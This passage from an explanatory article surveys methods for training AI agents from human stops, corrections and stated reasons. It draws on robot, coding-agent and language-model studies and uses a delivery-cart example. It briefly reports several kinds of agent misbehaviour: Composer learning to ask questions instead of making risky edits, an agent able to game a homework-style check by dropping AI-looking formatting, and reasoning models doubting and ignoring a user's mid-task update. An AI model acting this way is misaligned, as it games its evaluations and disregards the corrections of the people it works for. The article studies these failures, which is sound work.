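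### Asking about a changed scene

A program can also change the scene and ask the user whether the change matters. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), the program shows the user an altered scene to identify a visual feature that may have made a robot fail, such as a mug's texture. The user says whether that feature should affect what the robot does. If it shouldn't, the program makes copies of an earlier demonstration, changes the feature in them, and trains the robot on them.

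With the cart, such pictures could replace the extra trips. The supervisor could look at the same scene with the right parcel on board and say whether they would still have pressed the button, without anyone having to deliver a wrong parcel. But the program has to include the parcel among the features it varies, because the supervisor's answers can't identify a feature that none of the pictures change.

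In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021), the trainer supplies the alternative instead. After a negative mark, the trainer can name a better action for the same situation, or a situation in which the same action would have been right. The cart's supervisor might say "going straight would have been better" or "that turn would have been fine at the next junction". The program adds the alternative as a positive example and trains the network to represent the two cases differently.

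Naming a better situation comes closer to giving a reason than naming a better action does, but it helped less. In three simulated environments, suggesting better actions sped up TAMER's learning, while suggesting better situations gave mixed results. Karalus and Lindner suggest that a better action is more immediately useful because the agent already knows how to reach the situation where it applies. Unrelated correct examples helped less than either kind of alternative, so extra data doesn't explain the whole benefit. A program acted as the trainer throughout, and the experiments didn't measure how much effort a person would need to think of alternatives.

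### Spoken corrections to robots

People can correct a robot more naturally by talking to it. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave a two-armed robot two policies. A high-level policy chooses a short instruction based on the scene, and a low-level policy moves the arms to carry it out. A person who notices a problem says "stop" and then gives a correction such as "move a bit to the left", which temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction.

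The program saves each correction with the camera images, starting two seconds before the person spoke to allow for reaction time. It later trains the high-level policy to give similar instructions by itself, without changing the low-level policy.

Shi and colleagues tested the robot on packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 trials per evaluation. Live spoken corrections raised success rates at the stages of these tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. After training on the corrections, the robot's success rates without live help were 15 to 45 points higher than before. It began choosing instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before retrying a grasp. The people who corrected it had no background in robotics or computer science.

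These corrections mostly specify what the robot should do, not why. A person might say "move a bit to the left" because the gripper is about to miss a pen or because it is about to knock over a jar. The robot has to learn from the images when the same correction applies again. This worked for failures that kept recurring in the same three tasks, but that success is weaker evidence that the robot would act correctly in a different kitchen.

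### Text hints at the faulty point of a long run

Language models can make use of a written reason that a simpler learner couldn't read. A coding agent's run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad step has little effect on a reward for the whole run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct that step directly:

1. Choose a turn where the model could have done better, such as one where it called a tool that doesn't exist.
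2. Insert a short hint at that point, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools.
3. Calculate how likely the model is to produce each possible next token when it can see the hint.
4. Train the model to give similar probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

With the hint, the model is less likely to choose the missing tool and more likely to choose a valid one, so it acts as its own teacher. The reward for the whole run still applies, so the hint adds to ordinary reinforcement learning.

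Cursor used hints for many kinds of behaviour, including coding style and how the model communicates, but published no separate results for the hints. Composer 2.5 also trained on harder tasks and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so it is hard to tell how much of the model's overall improvement came from the hints.

The method also requires finding the faulty turn. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, but the first visible failure typically came around step 16. A user who pressed stop at step 16 and explained what looked wrong might describe only a consequence of the real mistake.

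Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to check each action before a coding agent takes it. The checker can allow the action, send it back with written advice, or pause the agent and ask a person for missing information. They trained it with help from a larger model that could see how recorded runs continued. The checker raised task completion by up to 14% on one set of coding tasks, and by up to 10% on another whose descriptions left out important details.

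### Training on the user's next message

People who use language models often type the reason without being asked. Several methods from 2026 use such text to train models, based on the same idea as Composer's hints. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, apply this idea to error messages and other feedback that explains why an attempt failed. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses the better second attempts that a model makes after a critique to train it to do as well on the first attempt, without a critique.

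Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use whatever the user writes next. For each token in the model's original answer, the program calculates

A = log π(token | conversation, next message) − log π(token | conversation)

Training makes a token more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for one word. If the comma's probability was 0.6 before the complaint and is 0.03 after it, its A is about −3.0. The word YES stays about as likely as before, so its A is close to 0. A mistake mark on the whole answer would have counted against YES too, although that word was correct.

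The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations drawn from a collection selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five benchmarks. For example, its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. When the researchers used a random sample of conversations instead, its maths and coding score fell to 13.4. A smaller model gained more in general chat but got slightly worse at maths and coding.

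The method can also adapt to one person. When a simulated user wanted short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 95% of the time after 200 interactions. In another test, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model's behaviour soon reversed too. When the next message was unrelated to the answer, A stayed close to 0, so a change of subject had little effect on the model's training.

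A relevant message can still teach the model the wrong lesson if it contains information the model couldn't have had when it responded. Suppose a user receives a good email in English and then asks for it in French. Given that message, the English words become less likely, so training penalizes them even though the user hadn't mentioned French before. This is useful if the user always wants French, but harmful if they needed it only once. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish well-meaning users from those trying to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

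*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) adds a set of hypotheses about what the user prefers, which the program refines over time. The model receives these hypotheses as both teacher and student, but only the teacher also receives the next message. In principle, the set could hold several explanations for a button press until a later message rules some out.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, measured what hints add to plain scores. After each response, a second model reads the user's reply and scores the response as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a useful correction, that model also writes a hint. The researchers simulated three users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first response met a user's preferences three times in a row:

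| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints helped when the agent also had scores but worked poorly alone, because many replies contain no correction. Storing notes about a user worked almost as well as retraining a separate model for that user, although the notes take up space in every later input.

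The simulated student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it. The test checked for signs such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. An agent could pass by dropping those features and still use phrases that sound AI-written. It would have learned the user's rules but not the reason for them.

### Using a reason without retraining

Most of these methods change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the lesson carries over to later tasks and to everyone who uses the model. An agent can also read the reason and apply it only to the current task, as Shi and colleagues' robot did when someone corrected it live.

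The right response to a stop depends on the reason for it. If a customer cancels an order, a delivery cart should turn back today but drive as usual tomorrow. If one customer wants parcels left at the side door, the cart should keep a note about that customer. If the cart was driving too fast beside the kerb, it should change how it drives everywhere.

Even within a task, an agent may ignore what it has just read. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a study first posted in 2025, interrupted models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers recorded each model's full reasoning on maths and coding problems. They then cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length and inserted one of three interruptions:

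- A stop made the model answer at once. Later stops generally gave better answers. After early stops on hard problems, some models carried on reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In coding tasks, they sometimes reasoned in the comments of the program.
- A request to hurry left the model free to continue thinking. On hard problems, some models gave up reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.
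- An update changed the problem. For example, it might say that scores ran from 1 to y instead of from 0 to y. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late.

When updates arrived 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. The model questioned whether the update was correct and continued with the original problem, despite instructions to expect updates.

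The researchers tried adding a few sentences, written in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier maths sets but only reduced it on harder maths and coding. The main tests used open-weight models, because the researchers couldn't interrupt the reasoning of commercial ones. Some of these models were quite small, and the smallest handled updates much worse than larger models in the same family, so today's strongest models may well do better.

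Agents that act in the world also have to repair what they have already done. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 website tasks, such as shopping and finding routes. A simulated user sent a message after the agent had completed 60% of the actions it would have taken if uninterrupted. The message added a missing requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew an unnecessary condition.

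Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 55% of the tasks after a message added a requirement, and the weakest completed 23%. Without the message, Opus completed 13%, so it made good use of the new information, usually within about ten actions. Opus might have failed some of the other 45% even with all the details from the start, so those failures can't all be counted as failures to adapt. The comparison runs can't rule this out because they didn't include the full request either.

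In another test, users sent up to three messages. Opus completed about 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three messages than with two, which suggests that a later message can interfere with an earlier one.

An agent can take in a reason without fully acting on it. In one case, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the route form and reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering.

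### The cost of asking and the limits of an answer

Giving a reason takes time, but it may take less than people expect. Guan and colleagues ran a test with human trainers on a driving game, with three half-hour runs of each method. Trainers who only marked actions gave 2,405 marks on average. Those who also marked objects gave 2,026, or 16% fewer, but their agents learned much better. Software had already outlined the cars and lanes, so the trainers mainly had to remove what didn't matter, which would take less time than typing a sentence after every press.

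The agent also doesn't need to ask every time. If the cart has to return to the depot whichever explanation is right, the agent can wait to ask until it gets there. An urgent stop should work at once, and the supervisor could explain it after the trip, just as Zhu and colleagues' drivers could add their lateness labels afterward.

A designer shouldn't reward the cart just for asking questions, because it may learn to ask instead of driving, as Cursor's Composer learned to ask instead of making risky edits. A sensible rule would be to ask only when the remaining explanations for the stop call for different behaviour and a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption.

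The answer may also be incomplete. A supervisor who says "too fast" may mean too fast for this street, and the cart may then drive too slowly on every road. If the parcel was also wrong, the supervisor may mention only the speed because it was more urgent.

With EXPAND, an incomplete explanation could do more harm than no explanation. If the supervisor marked the kerb but forgot the pedestrian beside it, the program would blur the pedestrian and train the cart to value its actions the same way whether or not a pedestrian was visible. A press without an explanation would have left the pedestrian as a possible reason.

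The agent is safer treating a stated reason as strong evidence that could still be wrong. If the supervisor names the real reason 90% of the time and says "too fast", the cart can drive slowly the next time the other three features are present. If the supervisor presses again, speed can't have been the whole explanation, and the cart should reconsider the kerb, the road and the parcel.

### A test of whether the agent has learned the reason

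Asking the agent why it was stopped would not be enough, because it could repeat the supervisor's words and behave as before. A better test would change the features separately. Suppose the supervisor stopped the cart because it had the wrong parcel. The experimenter would then try two kinds of trip:

- The cart has the wrong parcel, but it is in an unfamiliar town, on the right road, driving slowly and well away from the kerb. It should refuse to deliver the parcel.
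- The cart has the right parcel, but everything else is as it was when the supervisor pressed the button. It should deliver the parcel, correcting its route if necessary.

A cart that learned to avoid the place where it was stopped would fail both trips. One that became cautious about everything might pass the first but would fail the second. Nobody should press the button during the test, because that would give the cart new information.

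The experimenter should train three groups of identical carts. One would get presses alone, another would get presses with the supervisor's reasons, and the third would get presses with those reasons shuffled so that they no longer matched. If the carts with the correct reasons did better than those with shuffled ones, the content of the reasons must have helped. To compare reasons fairly with presses alone, each group should get equal supervisor time, so the carts without reasons would get more presses.

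For an agent based on a language model, the experimenter should run the test both with and without the supervisor's explanation in the text the agent reads. An agent that passes only with the explanation can use a reason but hasn't retained it. The test should also include cases that the reason covers but nobody mentioned in training. For instance, if training penalised the simulated student only for formatting, the experimenter could check whether its homework still contains stock phrases that make it sound as if a chatbot wrote it.
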